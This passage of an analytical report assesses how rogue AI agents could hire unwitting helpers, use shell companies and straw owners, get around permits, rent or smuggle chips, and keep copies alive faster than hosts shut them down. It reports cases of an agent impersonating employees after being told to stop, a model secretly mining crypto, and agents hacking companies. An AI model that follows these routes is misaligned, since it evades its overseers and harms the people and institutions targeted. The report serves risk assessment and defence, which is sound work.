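Whether an unwitting helper becomes suspicious depends on what he is used to. A stranger who offers a commuter $25 to photograph a warehouse will probably get a question or a refusal. The same request looks normal on RentAHuman, where other employers ask people to hold up street signs and water trees. Marketplaces for odd jobs therefore remove one warning sign, the strangeness of being asked, so suspicion has to come from the task itself. For example, a worker may readily photograph a building but hesitate to rent it in his own name.

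### Dividing a job so that nobody sees its purpose

An agent could try to avoid suspicion by giving each helper such a small part of a task that none of them can guess the overall plan. One automated system on RentAHuman posted seven jobs that asked people to phone a named organisation and send the answers back to a program. In one of them, the caller had to confirm a public institution's opening hours. The purpose may have been harmless, but a caller would have had no way of telling, because a request to check opening hours looks the same whatever the reason for it.

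Hiring people works for tasks that look ordinary on their own, that the agent can check remotely, and that don't require the same person each time. Most phone calls, photographs, deliveries and simple purchases qualify. An agent with some money should be able to get these done within days, and needing a person to do them will rarely be a bottleneck.

An agent that divides a plan among several helpers can hide its purpose from them, but the marketplace can still discover it because it has a record of every job. One account on RentAHuman posted under three different names, yet Mehta and Deshkumar could connect its 20 listings because the site had given the account a single identifier. The marketplace is therefore the best place to look for a divided plan, but someone would have to look and have a reason to treat harmless requests as suspicious when they appear together.

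Lending a name is a much harder job to divide. The owner of a bank account can see what passes through it, and so can the tax office. In the Chapman case, employers reported millions of dollars of wages under the names of real people who had never earned them, and any of those people could have found out from a tax bill. An agent can use a different person's name for each account, but each of those people could lead to its discovery for as long as the account is open.

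Work is also hard to divide when someone has to put the parts together. Ten people can each deliver one crate without learning anything, but whoever unpacks the crates and connects the machines will see what the machines make. Skilled laboratory staff are an extreme case, since they usually have to understand an experiment to do it properly. Someone who manages other helpers, as Kejia Wang did with at least five, has to know enough to answer their questions.

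For work like this an agent needs a committed proxy, a sponsor, or an incurious proxy who will stay that way for months if paid. The Wang case shows that such people exist and don't always charge much. But the people in that case had a human partner, whom one of them had known since school, and there is no comparable record of strangers doing the same for software. An assessor should treat an agent's need for one trusted person on site as a serious constraint, but can treat hiring a hundred strangers to run errands as a minor expense.

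## Permits, contracts and legal standing

Someone an AI agent hires can carry boxes and unlock doors, but only a legal person can enter into a lease or an employment contract, or hold a licence to serve alcohol. A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts and take part in a court case. Humans and companies are legal persons, but no major legal system gives AI agents that status.

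### The agent as a tool

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows a program to make a contract even if no human reads the terms. Its official commentary describes the program as a tool of the person who uses it, so the contract binds that person. If an agent that runs a café orders 3,000 rubber gloves by mistake, the company behind the café owes the supplier for them.

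In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for false information that its chatbot had given a customer. The chatbot had told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had flown. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

An agent that holds the key to a crypto wallet controls the coins in practice, but it doesn't legally own them and couldn't sue a thief. It can type a name on a lease, but the landlord has no legal tenant unless the agent is signing for a person or company. Authorities license people and companies, and can later inspect or ban them. A court can't fine an agent that owns nothing or imprison one that has no body. It can't imprison a company either, but it can fine or dissolve the company and imprison its directors.

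A sponsor solves most of these problems by signing for the agent. An agent without a sponsor can often ignore them, because many sellers never ask who the customer is. If it orders paper cups under a false name, they will still arrive even though the contract may be unenforceable. Lack of legal standing matters when the other party, such as a landlord, might need to sue, or when an official will only deal with a legal person.

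### Rules that act before and after

Some legal rules prevent an act by withholding something it requires, as when a pharmacist won't hand over morphine without a prescription. Others rely on a penalty afterwards. Nothing stops a driver from speeding, but the prospect of a fine makes most drivers slow down.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability after the fact works poorly when the wrongdoer can't pay for the harm or is likely to escape a lawsuit. Both problems are extreme when the wrongdoer is an AI agent without a sponsor.

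Penalties still matter to such an agent because police who investigate a crime may find the agent. In the formula for repeated attempts, enforcement raises d, the risk of fatal discovery. Doubling the number of investigators might nearly double d, but harsher penalties, such as longer prison sentences, have no direct effect on it.

The severity of penalties matters to the people an agent needs. An accountant or engineer who helps an agent risks prison and the loss of a professional licence.

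Some permit requirements are enforced only after someone breaks them. A café owner can put tables on the pavement without permission, and nothing happens until an inspector walks past. An assessor should therefore ask whether any supplier would refuse to serve an agent that lacked the permit. If none would, the requirement can expose the agent but is unlikely to stop it.

### A café in Stockholm

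The best record of an agent dealing with officials comes from a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April 2026. The company put an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini, in charge. According to AP, it told Mona to make a profit, be friendly and work out the details itself. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Andon Labs signed the lease and sent it to Mona, which turned it into a list of tasks ranked by urgency. The urgent tasks included registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit on time.

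| Step | What Mona did | What Andon Labs supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | Analysed it and listed the deadlines | The tenant |
| Electricity and internet | Set up the contracts | A business to bill |
| Food handling | Obtained the permit | The business responsible for the food |
| Outdoor seating | Obtained the permit on a later attempt | The premises |
| Alcohol | Emailed the licensing office | Employees' names, which Mona used without permission |
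| Staff | Advertised, interviewed and chose | The legal employer |

Many Swedish filings require BankID, an electronic ID that people use to log in and sign documents. A consortium of banks developed it, and the software researcher Monperrus describes it as almost a monopoly. Each BankID belongs to one person, who normally needs a Swedish identity number and a bank account to get it. Registering a business for tax online, for example, requires a login with BankID or a similar electronic ID. An agent can prepare the form, but a person has to log in and sign it, so filing the café's tax registration online would have required someone at Andon Labs.

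Outdoor seating was an exception because the Swedish police, who issue permits for tables on public land, accepted online applications without BankID. Mona applied with a sketch of the seating, which it had generated without having seen the street. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that the police sent the sketch back for revision. Mona later got the permit.

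The police could check the sketch against the street, so they had less need to know who had drawn it. They caught the bad drawing but treated it as an ordinary applicant's mistake and let Mona correct it. An agent treated this way can try again without penalty and is told what to fix.

Willison objects that experiments like this take up the time of officials who never agreed to take part. A few hundred agents could also make the queue longer for everyone, because an application that costs an agent a few cents may take a police officer an hour. The police could respond by charging more or by requiring BankID. The gap that Mona used exists because an authority chose not to require identification, and the authority could close it.

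Mona was less honest with the alcohol licensing office. It sent emails in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did the same thing under another employee's name. The emails might have sped up a reply, but they couldn't have met the requirements for the licence. A Swedish municipality has to examine the applicant's finances and record, and somebody in the business normally has to pass a test on alcohol law. The episode mainly shows that a sponsor can fail to stop an agent from misusing its employees' names, even when it is watching closely and has told the agent to stop, as Andon Labs had.

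Swedish labour inspectors also looked into the café, and its co-founder Lukas Petersson said it passed, according to Lichtenberg. This is some evidence that a business managed by software can meet Swedish standards, although Petersson has an interest in saying so, and AP reports that Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours. Andon Labs employed everyone who worked there, so the case doesn't show that an agent can be an employer.

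The paperwork seems to have taken little time. A screen in the café shows Mona's results since 15 March, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), and Business Today (2026) gives the opening date as 18 April. If the count began when Mona took over, Mona needed about five weeks to hire staff, find suppliers and satisfy the authorities.

Customers have been harder to find. By June, Mona had lost nearly 94% of its starting money. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on most days in November the café made fewer than ten sales, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

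Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for Luna's shop in San Francisco, according to PYMNTS. The rent totals $270,000, far more than Luna had in its account, but the landlord could accept that because a company owed the rent. An agent without a sponsor could offer to pay the full rent in advance, if it had the money, but most landlords would still want to know who would be liable for a fire.

People who want agents to shop for them can keep the final approval for themselves. In *Ukens notater #91*, Staugaard (2026) describes an agent whose first purchase failed because it required BankID, Norway's electronic ID, which he didn't want the agent to access. The agent now does everything up to the payment, and he approves each payment on his phone. This protects him well as long as he reads what he approves.

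*Lånade ut mobilen på restaurang* (Gräsberg, 2026) reports that a Swedish court convicted two men of fraud after they took over other people's BankIDs and used them to transfer money and rent a car. An agent could in principle do the same with a stolen identity, but this fraud required people to meet the victims, and it led to convictions.

### A company with no members

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that software could get most of the benefits of legal personhood without any change in the law. His idea used the limited liability company, or LLC, a common form of American business. Its owners, called members, write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern's procedure has four steps:

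1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to doing whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers money and other property to the company.
4. The person leaves, and the company continues with no members.

The software would still not be a legal person, but the company would be, and it would own the property and sign the contracts that the software chose.

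The fourth step is difficult because, under the uniform act on which many states base their laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replied that this is a default rule. The act doesn't include it among the provisions that an operating agreement can't change, so the founder could override it. Bayern also suggested a fallback in which two companies own each other, so that both always have a member.

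Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019) that Bayern had misread the statutes. He argued that legislators wrote these laws for businesses that people own, and that a court wouldn't treat a gap in the wording as permission for something the legislators never intended. No reported case appears to have settled the question. Wyoming came closest to Bayern's idea in 2021, when it allowed software to manage certain LLCs, but it required each one to have at least one member.

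Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies controlled by software would do best at crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish is an advantage. He also doubted that states would stop them, because states compete for the fees that companies pay to register.

LoPucki's argument doesn't depend on who is right about the 90 days. A company can have a nominal human member who does whatever the software decides, and this requires no unusual reading of the law. This arrangement would also be safer for an agent in hiding, because a company with one obscure owner looks like millions of others, whereas one without members would puzzle any banker or landlord who asked to see its documents. The agent would need a willing person in either case, because only a legal person can take Bayern's first three steps.

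Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, animals and natural features such as rivers. North Dakota passed a law against AI personhood in 2023, and Utah did so in 2024. These laws rule out the route in which a court or legislature gives an agent rights of its own, but they have little effect on Bayern's route, in which the legal person is the company. An Ohio bill from 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

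Even that would be hard to enforce against an owner who quietly follows an agent's advice. Many honest business owners now follow a model's advice too. An official would have to show that the owner had stopped making decisions, and the company's records would look the same whether or not the owner had.

### Finding the person behind a company

Governments already try to identify a company's beneficial owner, the person who really controls it, mainly to combat money laundering. A strict disclosure rule would force an agent's company to name a person whom the police could question.

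The United States came close to such a rule, then withdrew it for most companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, would have made about 32 million companies report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so the rule now covers only foreign companies that register to do business there, and they don't have to report American owners. States generally ask for little ownership information when someone forms an LLC.

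Britain has become stricter. Companies must have at least one human director and must publicly name anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes or otherwise controls the company. Since November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity, usually by matching a document to a live face, and existing directors had a year to do the same. EU countries also keep registers of beneficial owners, but the EU's highest court ended general public access in 2022, so outsiders usually need to show a legitimate interest, as journalists and anti-corruption campaigners can.

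Bank checks close part of the American gap. Since 2018, US rules have required banks to identify the people who own at least 25% of a company that opens an account, along with one individual who controls it. Bayern's company would fail this check because it has nobody to name. An agent could therefore have a valid company but be unable to pay its bills from a bank account.

None of these systems would detect an agent that works through a straw owner, someone who legally owns the company but follows the agent's orders. British rules cover people who control a company without owning shares, but an agent isn't a person, so the register has no category for it. Disclosure mainly makes it riskier to be a straw owner, because the owner's name stays on a public record next to everything the company does, and one person who owns thirty unrelated companies may attract attention.

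### Where permits are hardest to get around

Permits that require only paperwork are a minor obstacle for an agent, because agents are good at filling in forms. *Checklist for starting a restaurant, cafe, food truck or other food service*, from Verksamt, the Swedish government's website for businesses, covers alcohol, tobacco, outdoor terraces, signs, camera surveillance and rebuilding. A small café could need half a dozen approvals, and an agent could draft all the applications in an afternoon, but it can't make the authorities answer any faster.

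The times below come from British, Swedish and US legislation and official guidance. They are deadlines or estimates for a complete application, and a disputed case can take much longer.

| Permission | Official time |
|---|---|
| Registering a company online in Britain | Usually 24 hours |
| Opening a food business in Sweden after notifying the authority | 2 weeks |
| US registration to handle controlled drugs | 4 to 6 weeks |
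| Planning permission in England, small project | 8 weeks |
| Planning permission in England, large project | 13 weeks, or 16 with an environmental assessment |
| Licence to serve alcohol in Sweden | Up to 4 months |
| US air pollution permit for a large new factory | Up to 1 year |

These waits take away much of an agent's speed advantage. Suppose a consultant needs four weeks to prepare an application for a large project in England, and an agent needs a day. Using the agent shortens the whole process from 17 weeks to just over 13, or by less than a quarter. Both the agent and the consultant can apply for several permits at once.

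Applying for planning permission also draws attention to the applicant. English councils publish applications and invite neighbours to comment, and a neighbour who opposes a warehouse may spend weeks finding out who wants to build it. An agent can avoid this by renting a building that already has permission for its intended use. This works for an office or an ordinary workshop but is much harder for a chemical plant, because few suitable sites exist and their owners choose tenants carefully.

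Inspectors who visit the site are harder to satisfy than officials who only read forms. GAO, the US federal audit office, tested this by applying for licences for radioactive materials on behalf of fictitious companies. In 2007 it reported that it had obtained a genuine federal licence in 28 days, but had withdrawn a second application, in Maryland, after state officials said they would inspect the premises. The federal regulator then tightened its procedures and began visiting unfamiliar applicants. In 2016 GAO reported on three more attempts. Two failed when officials looked closely at the business, and one succeeded because officials accepted assurances about security measures that the company hadn't yet put in place.

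Three attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the change is in the expected direction. For a visit, an applicant needs premises and someone to show the inspector around, and the inspector may notice things that no form mentions. An AI agent needs a human proxy at each visit who can answer technical questions in person. The successful attempt shows that a visit offers little protection if the inspector accepts promises.

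An agent also needs a person for work that only a licensed professional may do. Many American building projects require a professional engineer to take responsibility for the plans, and a licence normally requires a degree, about four years of experience and an examination. An agent can't get a licence, but it can hire an engineer by email for a few thousand dollars. Unlike an errand runner, the engineer will study the plans, and approving something suspicious could end their career. The requirement is a modest expense for an ordinary building, but a serious obstacle if the plans reveal a purpose that no honest engineer would accept.

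Controlled materials are the clearest case of a permit that can stop a purchase before it happens, because sellers have to check it. An American supplier of controlled drugs must make sure that an unfamiliar buyer is registered. A supplier of radioactive material must verify that the buyer's licence covers the type and amount ordered. A seller that skips the check risks its own licence, so the threat of punishment falls on a business with a lot to lose. To get around such a rule, an agent needs a licence holder to buy for it, a supplier willing to break the law, or someone to steal the material. Laboratories that handle biological materials work under further licences of their own.

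An AI agent doesn't need its own licence if it acts for an organisation that has the right one. For example, a pharmaceutical company's AI purchasing agent can order controlled substances under the company's registration. The supplier checks only that the company may have them, not whether anyone there wanted the order, so the company's own purchasing controls have to catch unwanted orders.

### Who pays when an agent breaks the law

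A Swedish academic interviewed by AP asked who would be to blame if one of Mona's customers got food poisoning. For a café the answer is fairly clear, because European food law holds the business that sells the food responsible, even if its mistake was choosing a careless manager.

The law on break-ins by AI agents is less clear. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a human telling them to. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) concludes that the law would be clear if a person had done this, but that nobody can yet say who is liable when an autonomous agent does it.

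The uncertainty comes partly from the difference between criminal and civil law. Computer crime laws mostly punish people who break in on purpose. The agent acted on purpose but can't be a defendant, and a developer who neither wanted nor expected the attack probably lacked the necessary intent. Civil law offers the victim more, because a negligence claim doesn't require intent. The victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that harm of this kind was foreseeable.

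Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in a California civil case by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

Foreseeability is also central to the lawsuit that California brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If California wins, developers will have a stronger financial reason to contain their agents. Whoever wins, developers will find it harder to argue that the next attack was unforeseeable, because they now know that such attacks happen.

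A new European directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person won't have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but only individuals can claim, so a hacked company would have to rely on other laws.

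All these rules depend on finding a defendant who can pay, such as OpenAI. If a sponsor puts an agent in a separate company with $1,000 in the bank, the agent's victims may recover little more than that, because owners aren't normally responsible for a company's debts. Courts make exceptions when a victim proves fraud or abuse, but that can take years.

When an agent has no sponsor, its victims can try to sue whoever released it, if they can find that person. The authorities can also try to seize its money. American prosecutors can bring a forfeiture case against property rather than its owner, so they could ask a court for the contents of a crypto wallet without the court first having to decide whether an agent can own anything. To collect, they would still need the private key or the help of a company that can freeze the coins.

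## Computing power and chips

An agent can keep working after the police freeze its money, at least until its next bill is due. But it stops at once if its hosting company switches off the machine, unless another copy is running elsewhere. An agent therefore needs a second machine to survive a shutdown, and it may need thousands to train a better version of itself.

### Access, copies and training

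Almost all advanced AI runs on GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics that do many calculations at once. The usual yardstick for prices is the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. On Akash, a marketplace for rented chips, an H100 cost an average of $2.73 an hour in November 2026. At that price, an agent's possible needs compare as follows:

| Need | Hardware | Cost | Who can cut it off |
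|---|---|---|---|
| Buying access to someone else's model | A small ordinary server | A few dollars a month, plus about $1 to $15 an hour for the model | The model's developer, any reseller, the server's host |
| Running a mid-sized open model | 4 H100s | $7,900 a month | The host |
| Running a large open model | 8 H100s | $15,700 a month | The host |
| Running a model ten times larger, uncompressed | 160 H100s | $314,000 a month | The host, with fewer alternatives |
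| Adapting an existing model | 8 H100s for a week | $3,700 | The host |
| Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 | About 2,000 chips for two months | $7.6 million | A large cloud company |
| Training with 10^26 operations | 32,000 H100s for three months | $190 million | A few cloud companies, chip suppliers, power companies, governments |

An agent that buys access to a model needs no GPUs. Its scaffold runs on a cheap server and sends each request to the company that runs the model. That company can read every request and refuse any of them, which gives it more control than any other supplier in the table. After the July 2026 break-in, investigators at Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyze records of the attack. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*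 (2026). Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines.

To run a model, an agent mainly needs hardware with enough memory. Each of the model's weights takes up about one byte, or half a byte if compressed further. A model with a trillion weights, about the size of the larger open models, takes up about 500 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so eight can hold the model and leave some space for the text the model is processing. A model with 27 billion weights fits on a good gaming graphics card.

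Running a private copy of a model costs more than buying access. MiniMax says its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour, but the model has some 230 billion weights, and a private copy needs roughly four H100s, which together rent for $11 an hour. MiniMax can charge less because one set of chips serves many customers at once. An agent could use the same capacity to run dozens of instances of itself on one rented machine.

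The developer of an open model can't switch off a private copy, but the host can, and a court can order the host to. An agent running on a closed model must also steal its own weights before it can run them elsewhere. Copying ten trillion weights at one byte each would take 22 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which would make the theft even slower.

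Training costs vary much more. An agent could adapt an open model to a narrow task on one machine in a week, but training a good model from scratch takes far more computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and put the cost at $5.6 million, not counting research and earlier experiments. At the Akash rental price, the same training would cost $7.6 million.

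The last row of the table uses 10^26 operations, the threshold above which California law treats a model as a frontier model. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run typically achieves around 40% of that, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. The chips also have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, so the agent couldn't easily spread the training across hundreds of small hosts, as it could copies of a finished model.

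These prices vary between sellers. In October 2026, eight H100s for a month cost about $23,000 at the listed rates of Runpod and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, and $39,600 at Amazon's on-demand rate, according to prices collected by IntuitionLabs. Prices have also been rising. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents rose 40% as demand for AI models surged. For the newest chips, the median rent rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Akash says on-demand capacity effectively sold out in early 2026. During a shortage like that, an agent may have to wait for chips even if it has the money to rent them.

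An agent could buy chips instead of renting them. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists one H100 at $25,000 to $35,000, so eight would cost at least $200,000, not including the server. The agent would then have no rental that someone could cancel, but it would need premises, electricity and a person to plug in and repair the machine.

### What agents have obtained so far

According to the podcast episode *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, in February 2026 an agent used Bitcoin to rent its own server from a company called LNVPS and to buy credits for its own model use from another called PayPerQ. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. It also funded a second agent, its "child", and did all of this without having to go through an identity check.

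A person had prepared most of this. The purchase was a project by Roland Bewick, a developer at the Bitcoin wallet maker Alby, and Alby (2026) calls it an experiment. Jake, a podcast host who interviewed Bewick, describes the agent as an assistant Bewick had created for email, programming and research. A person probably supplied the money too, since under Alby's instructions for OpenClaw users, the owner connects a wallet to the agent. The agent carried out the purchases itself, which is still more than the agents of 2023 could do.

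The sums were presumably small, because a basic server can cost as little as $5 a month. Nobody had to detect the purchase, since Alby publicised it. The new server held the agent's program, but the model ran on other companies' machines. PayPerQ could have cut off the agent, and its suppliers could have cut off PayPerQ. The case shows that software can buy access without identifying itself, but it isn't an example of an agent running its own model.

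An agent with its owner's credentials can obtain much more, sometimes by mistake. In May 2026 an agent tried to join DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practise running internet equipment. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes how the agent introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" and asked the administrators to register it. Its owner had told it to index the network and had given it an Amazon cloud key that would expire the following week.

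The agent decided it needed five large servers with 48 processors each, along with other equipment, and repeatedly created the whole set. The owner noticed a day later, when Amazon charged his card $6,531.30. Amazon eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports the hobbyists' estimate that a $5 server could have done the job. The hobbyists had spotted the agent at once, but they couldn't see what it was spending. Amazon could see the spending, but its billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, so an alert may arrive too late to stop a fast agent.

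InfoQ also describes a theft that shows why this delay matters. A thief stole the cloud keys of a three-person agency that normally spent $10 to $15 a month, and used $14,000 of Claude access in a day. Someone with such a key can use the access or resell it immediately, without needing an account, an identity document or chips. Amazon logs the start of a new machine within minutes, so customers can stop the spending much sooner if they set an alert on that event or forbid large machines, but neither the agency nor the DN42 owner had taken either precaution.

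Alibaba's AI model ROME took computing power from its own developers. The team was training ROME to use tools and write code when the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service reported a burst of violations from the training servers. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on the model, says they first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred across several training runs, the team compared their times with the model's logs. They found that ROME had used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, though neither was part of its task.

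Mining could make sense for ROME mainly because Alibaba paid for the chips and electricity. GPU mining has earned very little since 2022, when Ethereum, the largest network that used it, stopped needing miners. An agent that had to rent GPUs for mining would almost certainly lose money. The team responded by tightening ROME's restrictions and changing its training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. A company that monitored its network less closely might have noticed only a slightly slower training run.

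The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used a good deal of computing power, though they were after something else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) counts about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. OpenAI was paying for the models throughout. The agents reached several groups of internal servers, a limited set of internal datasets and some of the company's credentials. They worked from many short-lived machines, so losing any one of them didn't stop the attack.

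Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, from a combination of security alerts that its monitoring software had sorted using a language model. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it didn't yet know which model was responsible. A joint statement five days later named OpenAI's models. IST suggests that Hugging Face was an unusually well-prepared target. In late July Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude had entered the systems of three other organisations. Those intrusions, the earliest in April, had gone unreported for up to three months.

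### When copies outrun shutdowns

*Self-Sovereign Agent* gives the condition for a group of copies to persist while hosts shut some of them down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The left side is the rate at which a typical copy starts new ones, and the right side is the rate at which others shut copies down. Write λ and μ for short. If both rates stay constant, a group that begins with N₀ copies has on average, after t days:

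N(t) = N₀e^((λ − μ)t)

Suppose each copy starts a new one every 20 days and survives for 30 days, on average. Then the copying rate λ is 1/20 per day, the loss rate μ is 1/30 per day and the difference is 1/60, so the number of copies doubles about every 42 days (60 × ln 2).

A single copy would still be in a weak position, because its host might shut it down before it had started another. Let q be the chance that its whole line eventually dies out. The first event in its life is a shutdown with probability μ/(λ + μ), here 40%. Otherwise it starts a new copy, and then there are two lines, which both have to die out. So:

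q = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)]q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and μ/λ. When λ is larger than μ, q is the second, which here is 20/30. A line that begins with one copy therefore has a two-in-three chance of dying out, even though the average number of copies is growing. If ten copies start independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is (2/3)^10, or under 2%.

If the average life is halved to 15 days, the number of copies halves every 42 days instead of doubling, and every line eventually dies out. After six months, a hundred copies would shrink to about five. Defenders can achieve this by bringing the average life below 20 days, even if they don't find every copy quickly.

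The cases give some idea of how long a real copy might last. The DN42 agent's spree and the theft of the agency's keys each came to light within about a day, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted four and a half days. A group whose copies survived for one day would have to replace each of them more than once a day. But these agents spent heavily or attacked someone. A copy that quietly paid for one machine might last for months, though nobody has measured how long.

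The formula also leaves out money. Running a copy on eight H100s costs $524 a day. To also save the first month's rent for a new copy every 20 days, it would need about $1,300 a day, while the best agent in the vending machine simulation made $41. A copy that buys access to a cheap model costs perhaps $25 a day, so a group of such copies can grow much more easily. But if they all depend on the same model company, that company can stop them all at once.

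A single event, such as a model company recognising the copies' requests, could stop every copy in a large group as easily as in a small one. If such an event has a 5% chance of happening each month, the group has at most a 54% chance of lasting a year, however fast it grows. To reduce this risk, the copies would have to use different models, hosts and means of payment, and avoid behaving alike.

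The chip market would also limit growth. In the first example, a line that survived for a year would have about 1,300 copies on average. If each used eight H100s, the group would rent about 10,500 chips for about $20 million a month. Long before then, competition among the copies for customers and machines would lower λ, and investigators would raise μ as they examined many dead copies and learned what to look for. The exponential formula is therefore a fair description of only the first few months.

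### What cloud companies have to ask

Banks must identify their customers, but the United States has been slow to apply the same idea to computing. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required companies to work out which customers were foreign, check who they were, and report any that trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. By the end of 2025 the department had not made the rule final.

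Cloud companies therefore mostly decide what to ask of their customers. The large ones usually want a payment card and a phone number, and they often make new customers request permission before renting powerful GPUs. A customer who wants thousands of chips has to negotiate a contract with salespeople, who will look into the customer's finances. Some smaller companies rent out machines with eight H100s and ask for little more than payment. China requires customers of internet services, including cloud services, to give their real names.

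Agents could already rent machines in the RepliBench tests. An agent with no sponsor would choose a seller that doesn't check identity, so strict identity checks at the large companies would send it to the small ones. A rule that covered every seller in the United States and Europe would still leave sellers elsewhere, and people who rent machines for the agent in their own names. The rule would raise the agent's costs and put a name on record. That record could matter a great deal once a copy of the agent did something to attract the police, because any other copies rented under the same name would be shut down sooner.

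Such a rule would have changed little in the cases above. The DN42 owner, Alibaba and OpenAI were all legitimate users of the machines, and the thief who stole the agency's keys was using a legitimate customer's account. Only the OpenClaw agent bought from sellers that a new rule might have affected. A limit on machine size or an alert within minutes does more than any identity check against an agent that misuses its sponsor's resources.

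### Chip controls and smuggling

Export controls limit which countries can buy advanced chips. The United States has required a licence to send the most powerful ones to China since October 2022, and has changed the limits several times. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider applications to sell China the H200, a successor to the H100, case by case instead of refusing them by default.

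US chip export controls apply in the same way whether a person or an AI agent makes the buyer's decisions. In either case, a company in Texas can buy eight H100s without an export licence. The controls also cover the chips themselves more clearly than remote use of them, and Chinese companies have legally rented controlled chips in other countries. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department control remote access as well.

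Determined buyers can get around export controls by smuggling chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on scattered news reports, online advertisements and assumptions about how many shipments these sources miss.

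Prosecutors have stronger evidence for smaller quantities. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s over roughly eight months. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Authorities seized over $50 million in goods and money, and the owner of a Texas company pleaded guilty.

The smugglers had advantages that an agent without a sponsor would lack: companies with trading histories, people to receive and repack the goods, and buyers in a country whose government had little reason to help American investigators. They also needed to stay hidden only until they had delivered the chips, whereas an agent would have to keep its chips running at some address for as long as it wanted to use them.

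After a chip ships, its maker has little control over it. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and never should. Members of Congress have proposed requiring advanced chips to report their approximate location. This would help find chips smuggled into China, but it wouldn't expose an AI agent using a chip in an Ohio office, because the location would look normal.

### Could sellers refuse a rogue agent?

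Some researchers think governments could fairly easily stop a group of unsponsored agents from buying computing power if they knew about it. They think it is hard to prevent an agent from making money through crime, but much easier to prevent it from spending that money on computing power, because powerful chips come from few sources and cost enough that purchases can be traced. A larger group would also do more that people might notice. Governments alarmed enough to slow down AI development could presumably restrict chip sales too.

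Others think the chips have already spread too widely. Nvidia had sold about four million chips of the H100's generation by October 2025, and nobody tracks most of them after the sale. Eight chips are 0.0002% of that total. An agent could pay people to buy gaming cards in shops, or to set up what looks like an AI startup and buy better chips through it. If one country imposed strict controls, another might keep loose ones to attract business. Agents could also work in small, separate groups, as some insurgents and criminal hackers do, so that discovering one group wouldn't expose the rest.

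METR concluded that the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of rogue agents, according to *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, PulseAugur's summary of METR's analysis. But METR decided not to prioritize a separate test threshold for this threat, and to concentrate instead on measuring agents' general autonomy.

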